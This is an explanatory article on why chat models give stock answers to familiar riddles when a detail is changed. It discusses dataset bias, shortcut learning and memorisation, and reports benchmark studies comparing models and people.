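# Why chat models get familiar riddles wrong when a detail is changed

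## The feathers-and-bricks question and the wrong answers it drew

"Which weighs more, a pound of feathers or a pound of bricks?" is an old riddle with many versions. Some use lead, iron or gold instead of bricks, or a kilogram or a ton instead of a pound. The two sides weigh the same because the question gives them the same weight. Chat models such as ChatGPT usually get this right, but in 2023 users noticed that several of them also answered "they weigh the same" when one side was two pounds and the other was one. Researchers have since used such questions to test how much a model's answer depends on the question it is given and how much on similar text in its training data.

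People get the riddle wrong because they know feathers are light for their volume, and this association comes to mind before they register the words "a pound". Questions also seldom contain their own answers, so a listener in a hurry tends to hear a more sensible question about equal volumes. People who take their time rarely make the mistake. The answer changes when the riddle compares feathers with gold. Jewellers weigh gold in troy pounds of about 373 grams, while feathers are weighed in ordinary pounds of about 454 grams, so a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of gold. Texts about the riddle therefore don't all give the same answer, though "they weigh the same" is by far the most common.

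The original riddle is the widely published form, with its usual wording and numbers, and its stock answer is "they weigh the same." An altered riddle keeps most of the wording but changes a number or another detail so that the stock answer is wrong. For example, an altered riddle may compare two pounds of bricks with one pound of feathers. Answering it only requires knowing that two is more than one.

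### What the models replied

The earliest transcripts concern the original riddle, which models of the time could get wrong. Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?*, put 36 questions about everyday physics to the language models GPT-3 (OpenAI), Luminous (Aleph Alpha) and OPT (Meta). One question was whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier. GPT-3 chose the metal. Luminous and OPT chose the feathers, and OPT's explanation only repeated its answer. When the researchers replaced the feathers with other materials, GPT-3 chose metal over rock and lead over metal. Its answers fit a crude rule of picking whichever material is known for being heavier.

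Willig and colleagues also gave the models an unfinished sentence, which stated that most people say the metal is heavier and broke off after "but in reality". GPT-3 completed it with "they weigh the same", while Luminous and OPT still chose the feathers. So GPT-3 could give the correct stock answer in 2022, but it did not do so when asked the bare question.

A year later, chat models made the opposite error. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and that day e0m (2023) opened the thread *GPT-4* on the technology forum Hacker News, where users posted their first trials. One participant observed that ChatGPT handled the original riddle correctly but, when given two pounds of bricks and one pound of feathers, twisted its explanation to make the bricks weigh one pound. Another asked about two pounds of feathers and a pound of bricks. The reply, which this participant labelled as GPT-4's, began: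 "A pound of bricks weighs more than two pounds of feathers." It then suggested that the asker might have made an error, since the usual comparison is between a pound of each, which would weigh the same.

The label is uncertain because others in e0m's thread could not tell whether the paid version of ChatGPT was already running the new model, and some found that its replies still identified it as GPT-3. Another participant tried the new model and reported correct answers.

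Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot with web search, first said correctly that two pounds of feathers are heavier than one pound of bricks. A few sentences later, it said that the bricks and the feathers "both still weigh one pound in total". It also linked to the hours-old Hacker News discussion of this mistake.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, has an undated conversation with an unnamed chat model on its site. Asked to compare one pound of feathers with two pounds of bricks, the model answered that both weigh "the same amount, 1 pound", and that the question was meant to trick the listener into thinking otherwise. It ended by advising the user to double-check the information. The user objected that the model had not followed its own advice, but didn't give the right answer. The model then assigned one pound to the feathers and two to the bricks, and when asked again,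 it chose the bricks. It could evidently compare one with two, although the objection also signalled that its first answer was wrong, which left few others to try.

These replies are all wrong, but in different ways. The unnamed model on Hugging Face's site gave the stock answer and changed a weight to fit it. Bing Chat contradicted itself, giving the correct verdict and then the explanation for the original riddle. The reply labelled as GPT-4's named the wrong side, which is the error that people make about density, and gave the stock answer only for the question it assumed the user had meant. Explaining why models say "they weigh the same" therefore only partly explains that reply. Familiar text can also appear in a reply whose verdict is right. When a user asked ChatGPT whether a pound of feathers or a pound of feathers weighs more, it replied that a pound of feathers and a pound of bricks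 weigh the same, though the user had not mentioned bricks.

### How a language model arrives at a reply

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

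P(reply | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The probability of each word depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier words. If a reply happens to open with "Both", it is likely to continue with "weigh the same", and what follows has to fit that claim. This may be why the reply in the conversation on Hugging Face's site gave the weight of two pounds of bricks as one pound. It can't explain every wrong answer, since Bing Chat's reply opened correctly and went wrong later.

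The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of text from the web, books and other sources, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that comes next in the text receives a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the text. If "they weigh the same" nearly always follows the feathers riddle, giving those words a high probability whenever the riddle's wording appears lowers the error. This procedure does not directly reward attention to the number in the riddle, which hardly ever varies.

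Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. In the text it learned from, a question is not always followed by an answer. Willig and colleagues often saw Luminous and OPT repeat the question or turn it into a multiple-choice quiz with options A to D instead of answering it.

To get a chat model, developers train the base model further on conversations. They typically show it examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People disagree about whether this stage changes what a model can do or mostly its style. Interconnects' *GPT4*, a newsletter article on GPT-4's release, quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that RLHF did not significantly affect the base model's capability, and takes this as evidence that RLHF transfers a style. But OpenAI also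 reported, in a passage quoted by a participant in e0m's thread, that the base model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, and that the later training weakened this match.

Most chat services sample the next token, meaning they draw it at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives "same" a probability of 0.6 and "bricks" 0.4. At temperature 1, those probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, they become about 0.69 and 0.31, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "same" approaches one.

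This is why one transcript proves little. If a model gives the stock answer in three runs out of ten, a user who asks once has a 70 per cent chance of seeing a correct reply and concluding there is no problem. Ten separate runs would all be correct only about 3 per cent of the time. Something like this happened on Hacker News, where one participant reported that Bing Chat failed the question and another reported that it passed. Posted transcripts are also a biased sample, because people tend to post the failures.

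Experimenters deal with the randomness in two ways. Willig and colleagues switched it off, which makes a result repeatable but shows only the most likely path. Even then, GPT-3's answer depended on the wording. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) kept the temperature at 1 and asked nine models each of 60 questions ten times, for 5,400 replies in all. Repeated runs estimate how often an error occurs, which matters when two explanations predict different rates.

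The date of a test also matters. After a model's wrong answer to a riddle publicly embarrasses its company, the riddle can enter the next model's training text, or engineers can patch that one case. A later model that gets the two-pounds-of-bricks version right may only be repeating a new stock answer. One participant in the Hacker News thread distrusted reported fixes for this reason.

A model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer. The answer then depends partly on those steps, so a reply that first states that the feathers weigh one pound and the bricks two is less likely to continue with "the same". Reasoning models are chat models trained to work this way. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) includes a question with four options: a pound of water, two pounds of bricks, a pound of feathers and three pounds of air. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model,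 correctly chose the air. But this is only one question, and a list of four options resembles the original riddle less than a choice between two, so the written steps may not be why it answered correctly.

### Ways of altering a riddle

Experimenters change riddles in several ways, and the changes do not test the same thing.

The simplest change is to a number, which keeps the form of the question but makes the stock answer false. It matters which number changes. A model that merely associates bricks with heaviness will correctly say that two pounds of bricks weigh more than one pound of feathers. The same association gives the wrong answer when the question compares two pounds of feathers with one pound of bricks, and this version exposes the error in the reply labelled as GPT-4's.

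An alteration can also remove the trick. One well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and leave on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. Fascendini and colleagues changed the day he leaves to Monday, which is three days after Friday, so a reply about a horse is needlessly clever. They built 30 such pairs, each with an original riddle and a version without the trick. With extended reasoning switched off, the nine models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9 per cent on the originals and 50.7 per cent on the altered versions.

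In puzzles with rules, a third sort of change is to reverse a condition. In the river-crossing puzzle, a traveller has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds one of them at a time. The goat cannot be left alone with the wolf or the cabbage, so it goes first. One of the Hacker News participants replaced the wolf with a lion and reversed two of the conditions, so that the lion could not be left with the cabbage but the goat could. The lion then has to go first, because it cannot be left with either of the others. According to the participant, GPT-4 took the goat first, which leaves the lion with the cabbage, and proposed the same plan again after he pointed out the mistake.

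Finally, an experimenter can write a disguised riddle, which keeps the structure of a known riddle but uses unfamiliar objects, names or setting. Another participant rewrote the lion puzzle with objects of type L, G and C in place of the lion, the goat and the cabbage. In the reply he posted, the model moved L first, brought it back once C was across, and solved the puzzle. It also identified the puzzle as a classic river crossing, so the letters had not hidden its type. A single reply is weak evidence, but the comparison is useful because a model misled by familiar names should do better once they are gone, while a model that lacks the necessary logic should still fail.

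### The explanations on offer

More than one of the following explanations may be true of the same model, or even of the same reply.

The leading explanation is dataset bias, the view that the riddle's wording appears with its stock answer so often in the training text that the model gives that answer even after a detail has changed. A competing explanation is inability, the view that the model cannot make the comparison or do the planning that the altered question requires, and so falls back on familiar text. A third view draws on replies like the one in which the model suspected an error in the question. It holds that the model either treats the changed detail as the asker's mistake and answers the question it thinks was meant (the slip-repair account), or expects a trick and answers as though there were one. The last view is that chat training turns a base model that would have kept to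 the question into one that prefers the reply people usually want to hear.

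## What dataset bias, overfitting and counterfactual mean here

The dataset-bias account attributes the error to patterns in the training data. The feathers riddle is common in web text, and nearly every copy gives the two sides equal weights, so the words "feathers", "bricks" and "weighs more" predict "they weigh the same", whatever the numbers are. A model learns this association in pretraining. When a user changes a number, the familiar words can influence the model more than the new number does, and it gives the stock answer.

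Some of these premises are more certain than others. Developers of most chat models do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count how many copies of a riddle it contains. Fascendini and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by giving each model the first 40 per cent of an original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the 30 riddles almost exactly, which is hard to explain unless those riddles were in the training text. The premise about equal weights has exceptions, such as the versions with gold, and online discussions of the chat models' mistake have added more since 2023, so the bias may be weaker in newer models. The most disputed premise is that a learned association can override a number stated plainly in the question.

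### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 questions about feathers and bricks. In 9,950 of them the weights are equal, and in the other 50 they differ. These figures are invented. A predictor that uses the words and ignores the numbers does best by always giving "the same" a probability of 0.995. It is right 99.5 per cent of the time. Its average loss, measured as in pretraining, is

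−(0.995 × ln 0.995 + 0.005 × ln 0.005) ≈ 0.031 nats per question,

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A predictor that split its probability evenly between "the same" and "not the same" would lose 0.69 nats. The wording alone removes about 95 per cent of that loss, and learning to compare the weights would save only the last 0.03 nats per question.

The predictor has a loss of about 5.3 nats on each of the 50 altered riddles, and its most probable answer is wrong every time, but the average doesn't show this. Someone who tested it on 200 new questions from the same source would expect only one altered riddle among them.

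A real model need not ignore the numbers completely. It computes a score for each possible next token, and when two answers compete, the odds between them are *e* raised to the difference in their scores. A probability of 0.995 for "the same" means odds of 199 to 1, or a lead of 5.3. If the unequal numbers in an altered riddle shift the difference by 4.6 towards the right answer, "the same" keeps a lead of 0.7 and a probability of two thirds. If they shift it by 7, the probability of "the same" drops to about 15 per cent. The account is therefore consistent with a model that gives the stock answer in some runs and the right answer in others. But almost any error rate will fit the account unless someone measures the initial lead and the shift separately.

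Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that the stock answer may simply be a good bet. If questions that look like riddles nearly always need a trick, then looking for one is statistically rational. They reply that it makes no difference what this behaviour is called, since the model still has not checked whether the content of the question calls for a trick. The invented example supports their reply up to a point. Betting on "the same" is the best policy only for a predictor that cannot use the numbers. One that can use them can get every answer right, unless the number itself might be a mistake. The slip-repair account starts from that possibility.

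### Why a model that can compare numbers might not do so

The example leaves out everything else in the training text. Recipes, price lists and arithmetic exercises all compare quantities, and a model can learn from them that two pounds of anything is more than one pound of anything else. The unnamed model on Hugging Face's site made this comparison correctly after the user objected. In the invented data, comparing the weights gives the right answer 10,000 times, while relying on the wording gives it 9,950 times. A dataset-bias explanation therefore has to include a reason why the model relies on the wording when comparing the weights is more accurate.

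Chat models may rely on a riddle's familiar wording because it is easier to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data with two cues, the first of which indicated the right class 90 per cent of the time. When the second cue was right 85 per cent of the time but 64 times as strong in the input, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, and linear networks showed little. The researchers then drew the two cues as a coloured circle and a coloured square. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide.

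In the feathers riddle, the familiar words make up most of the question and all suggest the familiar answer. The change may be a single word, and to use it the model must find and compare both weights. By analogy, the familiar wording is the more available cue. Hermann and colleagues tested small networks and image classifiers, so their results show that these models can rely on an easier cue instead of a better one, but not that chat models do.

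Another possible reason is that once a model has learned the wording, there is little error left for it to learn anything else from. With this kind of loss, the size of each correction depends on the gap between the model's predicted probability and the actual answer. Before the predictor in the example has learned anything, the gap is 0.5 on every question, or 5,000 in total. Once it has learned the wording, the gap is 0.005 on 9,950 questions and 0.995 on the other 50, or about 100 in total. About 98 per cent of the training signal is therefore gone before the predictor has learned anything from the numbers.

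*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". In its analysis, a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one even when the rarer one indicates the class perfectly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect on points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the two classes, a network learned to use only horizontal position. Longer training and several standard remedies made no difference. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes similar behavior in animals. An animal that has learned that a flash of light means food sometimes fails to learn a new signal that predicts food equally well.

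Starvation would be worst if the training text contained almost no altered riddles. In the example, the 50 altered questions supply half of the remaining signal, and a large model might learn them as exceptions.

Both explanations are hard to apply to chat models, because they describe how a network fails to learn something, and a chat model has already learned to compare numbers. It may not have learned to use the comparison in questions that sound like the feathers riddle, because the comparison almost never changed the answer to such questions in its training data. This extension of the two explanations is plausible, but the experiments with artificial data did not test it.

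Repeated training data might also weaken a model's ability to carry a number from the question into its reply. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on mostly unique text plus a small portion repeated many times. When a model with 800 million parameters saw 0.1 per cent of the data 100 times, its performance on fresh text fell to about that of a model half its size. When 3 per cent of the data was repeated, at the most damaging rate of repetition, models copied a paragraph from their input only as well as models with a third of the parameters, while their general performance fell much less. The reply in which two pounds of bricks became one pound was a failure to copy. But general damage to copying should also cause errors on unfamiliar questions, so it doesn't explain why a model would fail mainly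 on riddles.

### Whether "overfitting" is the right word

Williams and Huckle (2024) tested chat models on altered puzzles and other questions in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, and concluded that the models were overfitting their web-based training text. One puzzle was based on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a losing door and then lets the player switch doors, which improves the player's chances. In the altered version, the host offers the switch without opening a door, so switching doesn't help. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus identified the puzzle as the Monty Hall problem and recommended switching. Williams and Huckle inferred overfitting from answers like this one and did not test it by changing the training data.

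Strictly speaking, a model overfits when fitting its training examples more closely makes it less accurate on new examples from the same source. The usual test compares its performance on the training text and on similar text held back from training. For example, in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained small language models for 60 passes through the data, and accuracy on the held-back text began to fall after about five. At the end, models trained on a collection of web pages correctly predicted 44 per cent of tokens in their training text and 28 per cent in new text.

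*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the large model GPT-3, concludes that the model did not overfit to a significant degree. The paper compares GPT-3's loss on training text with its loss on held-back text, after removing duplicates, and finds that the gap grew only slightly with model size and training time.

By this test, the rule that ignores the numbers is not overfitted, because it would again be right 99.5 per cent of the time on another 10,000 questions from the same source. It fails when questions come from a different source, such as users who deliberately change the weights.

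An average over all text could still hide overfitting to a few repeated passages. Hernandez and colleagues trained models that severely overfitted the repeated portion of their text, even though they saw most of the text only once. To check for this in a riddle, a researcher could write new wordings that keep the weights equal. A model that answered the old wordings correctly but failed on the new ones would be overfitting in the strict sense. If it answered both correctly and failed only when the weights differed, the problem would be dataset bias.

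Geirhos and colleagues have a more suitable name for this, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on new examples from the same source as the training data but fails on examples that differ systematically from that data. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than chance, because it had learned position instead of shape.

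Answering the feathers riddle from its wording is a shortcut in this sense. Dataset bias is the regularity in the training text that makes the shortcut possible, just as pictures of cows on grass let a classifier recognise cows by the grass. More text won't remove the bias if the proportions stay the same. If 995,000 of a million such questions compare equal weights, answering from the wording is still right 99.5 per cent of the time. *Gradient Starvation* suggests that favouring one dominant feature can protect a network from overfitting, provided the same feature dominates in the test data.

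Memorisation is a separate concept. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) count a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. They distinguish three cases: recitation of text with at least six copies in the training data, reconstruction of predictable patterns such as repeated phrases or rising numbers, and recollection of everything else. Recitation accounted for most of the memorised passages in the models they studied. The feathers riddle and its answer are too short for this test, which needs 64 tokens. The test Fascendini and colleagues used, which starts from part of a riddle, suits it better.

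For riddles, it helps to distinguish memorising the words from memorising a template. A model that has stored only the familiar wording should correctly compare two pounds of zinc with one pound of cork. If it has stored the frame "Which weighs more, a pound of … or a pound of …?" with the answer "the same", it may go wrong with any materials. Prashanth and colleagues point out that a model can use a template to produce text that never appeared in its training data. The reply that mentioned bricks when the user had asked only about feathers looks more like stored words, though it is a single case.

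Dataset bias doesn't require a model to memorise any particular text. The predictor in the example stores only the number 0.995. Memorisation isn't itself an error, since it helps a model answer the original riddle. Overfitting is an acceptable loose name for this behaviour, but testing on held-back text, the usual check for overfitting, is the wrong test here, because a model can pass it and still fail every altered riddle.

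### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual comparison is between what happened and what would have happened if one thing had been different. In language model research, that thing may be the question, the training data or the model's internal state.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave models familiar tasks under unusual conditions, such as addition in base 9, where 27 + 15 is 43. They attribute a drop in accuracy to "overfitting to the default" only if the unusual version is about as hard as the usual one. They use "overfitting" in the loose sense. They also checked whether a model had understood the new conditions by asking it a simpler question, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9.

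An altered riddle is a smaller change because it changes the input but keeps the rules for comparing weights. The matching check would be to ask the model how many pounds of bricks the question mentions. If the model correctly answers two but still answers the riddle with "the same", it has identified the number without using it in its answer. Changing a detail can therefore show whether the answer depends on that detail. The comparison alone cannot show why the answer failed to change, because dataset bias, slip repair and a search for a trick can all produce the same wrong reply.

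Zhang and colleagues changed the training data. They measured how much better models predict a text when they have trained on it:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x when x is in the training data − average accuracy on x when it is not

To estimate this, they trained 400 small models for each of three text collections, each on a random quarter of the documents. An old news item in capital letters scored about 0.65. Notices about stock options, which differed mainly in the company's name and the prices, scored about 0.04, because models trained without one notice had still seen many like it.

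The same problem would arise with the feathers riddle. If the collection held 100 copies of it, the chance that a random quarter of the collection contained none would be less than one in a trillion. A useful experiment would have to remove every copy and close variant, or add altered riddles with their right answers. If the error then disappeared, the riddle's text would be the cause, at least in the models tested. But that result could also fit the slip-repair account, since a model that had never seen the original riddle could hardly treat the changed detail as a slip.

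Other researchers change a model's internal state by running it on a question and replacing some of the numbers it computes with numbers from a run on a different question. If replacing the numbers linked to "feathers" changes the answer from "the same" to "the bricks", those numbers helped to produce the stock answer. The method can also show whether the model represents the riddle's changed weight but fails to use it. Hernandez and colleagues found that repeated data weakened induction heads, parts of a network that continue a pattern by finding its earlier occurrence. To show that this weakening caused the copying errors, researchers would have to disable or restore the heads and check whether copying changed. Even a successful intervention explains only how a trained model produces an answer, not which training text made it work that way.

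### What the account predicts

If dataset bias causes the error, models should fail most often on altered versions of the riddles they know best. If they lack the ability to solve the altered riddles, failures should depend on how hard the question is. Fascendini and colleagues found that when a model could reproduce more of an original riddle, its odds of a correct answer were higher on that riddle (multiplied by 1.43) but lower on the altered version (multiplied by 0.76). This favours dataset bias over inability, though well-known riddles may differ from others in ways besides frequency. It does not rule out slip repair or a search for tricks, since both also depend on recognising the riddle.

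Disguising the altered riddle, as with the lion puzzle rewritten in letters, should also make it easier for a model if its mistakes come from dataset bias, but not if it lacks the ability to solve the riddle.

If this account is right, the wrong answer should also be the familiar riddle's stock answer, that the two weigh the same. But when Williams and Huckle asked GPT-4 Turbo the four-option question that o1-mini answered correctly, it chose two pounds of bricks over three pounds of air. An association between bricks and heaviness explains this better than the riddle does. A defender of the account could call that association dataset bias too, since it is also a regularity in text. But they would then have to predict which regularity the model will follow, because otherwise the account would fit any answer.

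If dataset bias causes the errors, the size of the change should matter less than it would under slip repair. A rule that ignores the numbers fails as often with 200 pounds of bricks as with two. A model that repairs slips should fail less often with 200, because few people would write 200 when they meant one. But if the numbers have some influence, as in the calculation with scores, errors might also become less frequent under dataset bias, so a constant error rate would be more informative than a falling one.

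Telling the model that the changed number is intentional should stop it from correcting the number as if it were a mistake, but should have less effect on errors caused by dataset bias. Any added sentence also makes the question look less like the original riddle, so the experimenter needs a comparison version with an equally long sentence that doesn't mention the number.

Geirhos and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, not crediting a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning explains its behaviour equally well. This rule would favour dataset bias over slip repair, which requires the model to work out what the asker meant. But it is only a default for when evidence is missing, and these two tests could supply that evidence.

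Dataset bias should already be present in the base model, which should therefore give a high probability to "the same", the original riddle's answer, even after the riddle is altered. If chat training causes the error instead, the base model should favour the right answer. Base models often don't answer questions, so researchers would need to compare the probabilities they give to the possible answers.

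Training on altered riddles with correct answers should reduce the error even if the model gets no other practice with numbers. Fascendini and colleagues leave open whether such training would work, whether any improvement would extend beyond riddles, and which features of a riddle trigger the wrong strategy. If the model has learned a separate association for each riddle, correcting the one for the feathers riddle should do little for the riddle about the cowboy's horse. A broader improvement would suggest that the model had learned to expect a trick from anything that sounds like a riddle.

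## How often models fail on altered riddles

A model that fails an altered riddle may also fail the original, so a failure rate means little without a comparison. Fascendini and colleagues tested models on 30 matched pairs of riddles, and the models averaged 84.9 per cent on the originals and 50.7 per cent on the altered versions. The researchers collected the originals from the web and removed the trick from each, keeping the structure and length of the sentences. They sent each question to the models separately and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation.

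### Differences between models

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, some by far more than others. The table shows the percentage of correct replies. The last column shows the share of the 30 original riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the opening.

| Model | Originals right (%) | Altered right (%) | Drop (points) | Originals recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
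| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 10.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 17.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 23.0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 42.7 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 43.2 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 63.1 | 43 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the originals and the lowest on the altered versions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, beat it on the altered riddles by 23 points. The errors are hard to attribute to a lack of ability, because that would mean the larger model is worse at working out that a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and stays one night leaves on Monday.

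Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception, and without it the average on altered riddles would be 46 per cent. The researchers report that no reply used extended reasoning, but they switched reasoning off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro works through hidden steps by default, this may explain part of its lead, although Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 47 points. The newest models in the test are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Companies have since released newer models, and the scores vary so widely that they are a poor guide to how those would do.

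Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the replies and labelled each one "inventive" if it relied on wordplay, a double meaning or some other trick, or "literal" if it took the question at face value. The models were inventive in 82.7 per cent of replies to the originals and 49.7 per cent of replies to the altered riddles, so they responded to the change, but often not enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in about 3 per cent of its replies to altered riddles and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 78 per cent.

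Of the wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8 per cent were inventive, meaning that they used a trick. Of every 100 replies to altered riddles, about 45 were wrong and used a trick, while only four or five took the question literally and still got it wrong. This is further evidence that the errors don't come from inability, at least on questions as easy as these.

The figure for inventive answers is weaker evidence for dataset bias, because "inventive" covers more than the stock answer. For the altered cowboy riddle, saying that the horse is called Sunday repeats the stock answer, while saying that the cowboy crossed a time zone introduces a new trick. Both count as inventive, and the published figures do not separate them. A model that repeats remembered answers would produce mostly the first kind, but a model that tends to give trick answers to anything that sounds like a riddle could produce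 either.

### Riddles the models knew best

The table's last column comes from a completion test in which Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle. They chose that length after a pilot, because the first 20 per cent was often too little to identify the riddle, and after 60 per cent little remained except the usual closing question, which a model could guess. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared, in order, with the real text. All nine models completed the riddle about an echo, which begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", almost word for word. Six did the same with a riddle about a map. There were other riddles that no model could complete.

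Better recall of a riddle multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. These factors are odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong:

odds = p / (1 − p)

An accuracy of 84.9 per cent on the original riddles means odds of about 5.6 to 1, and 50.7 per cent on the altered ones means odds of about 1 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.5. In general, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the odds fall.

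The factors of 1.43 and 0.76 are for an increase of one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a score from the average) in the recall score. For a model with average accuracy, that increase raises accuracy on the original from 85 to about 89 per cent and lowers accuracy on the altered version from 51 to about 44 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 1.10 to 1.84 and 0.64 to 0.90, both exclude 1.

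The drop of seven points is in the direction the dataset-bias account predicts, but it is small beside the gap of 34. This may be partly due to the measure. A model can have stored the answer "a horse" without the riddle's exact words, and a single continuation per riddle is a noisy sign of what it has stored. Qwen3.5 completed only one riddle almost word for word and still lost 23 points on the altered versions.

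Comparing whole models shows a similar pattern, with one large exception. The three models that recalled no more than 10 per cent of the riddles scored between 50 and 57 per cent on the altered versions. Five of the other six scored between 35 and 47 per cent. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got more than twice as many altered ones right. A model can therefore recall a riddle and still answer the altered version correctly. Dataset bias may make the stock answer more likely, but something else must explain why one model gives it and another does not.

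### People on the same questions

Fascendini and colleagues also gave the riddles to 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool. Each person answered three originals and three altered riddles in random order, on paper and without a time limit. They got 50.5 per cent of the originals and 80.5 per cent of the altered versions right, the reverse of the models' pattern. People looked for a trick in only 11.6 per cent of their answers to altered riddles. Taking the riddle literally accounted for 57.6 per cent of their errors on the originals. Despite the opposite patterns, the overall averages were similar, at 65.8 per cent for people and 67.9 per cent for the models.

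The comparison between people and models is not entirely even. The researchers discarded eight of 600 answers because they came from people who already knew the riddle, but the models had plainly seen many of the riddles in training. Someone who had often heard the cowboy riddle might also mention a horse, so a fairer comparison would recruit people who knew the originals well. Participants also answered both kinds of question in one sitting, so they may have realized from an easy one that not every question had a catch, whereas the models saw each question alone.

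The human scores are a useful check on the wording of the altered riddles, because people would have failed badly worded ones too. People got 19.5 per cent of answers wrong, while the average model got 49 per cent wrong. Poor wording could therefore explain at most roughly 19.5 percentage points of the models' error rate.

### Changes that call for a different method

The gap is even wider on puzzles from schoolbooks and children's collections. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a test made of 158 pairs of text puzzles and 57 pairs of picture puzzles, all in Chinese. Seventeen annotators gathered the originals from the web and rewrote them. Each altered version had to look as much like the original as possible, need a completely different method, and have only one reasonable answer.

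In one original problem, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for eight hours on a 3 km/h current, and the question is how long the return takes. The boat covers (15 + 3) × 8 = 144 km downstream and returns at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, so it needs 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts for the eight hours, so it covers 3 × 8 = 24 km and needs two hours to return. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 added the boat's own speed to the current, as in the original, and answered 12 hours.

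It made the same mistake when the researchers replaced "drifting" with "floating", but its answer reflected the change when they used both words. These results come from only a handful of conversations, but they fit the idea that two answers compete on score and that it took more than one changed word to alter which scored higher.

On the text puzzles, o1's accuracy fell from 86 per cent on the originals to 30 per cent on the altered versions, and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86 to 23. The average drop across all the models tested was 52 percentage points, and none did better than o1 on the altered puzzles. The researchers ran each question five times, and o1 got at least one answer right on only 43 per cent of the altered puzzles. It failed all five times on the other 57 per cent, which is too consistent to be explained by bad luck in sampling.

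Part of the drop comes from puzzles that no longer have a solution. In 32 of the 158 altered text puzzles, the right reply is that the task is impossible, such as finding the odd ball with an inaccurate balance. Models nearly always gave a solution anyway, and on these puzzles o1 scored 14 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 3 per cent. But without them o1's score on the altered set would rise only to about 34 per cent, so most of its errors are on puzzles that can still be solved.

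To check whether the models were treating the changed words as typing errors, Yan and colleagues repeated the test with an opening sentence that guaranteed the puzzle was correct and asked for a strictly literal reading. The average drop in score shrank from 52 points to 47, and o1's score on altered puzzles rose from 30 to 41 per cent. But the added sentence lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles from 82 to 44 per cent. When asked whether a coin game was fair, for example, Gemini answered that the question had not defined fairness.

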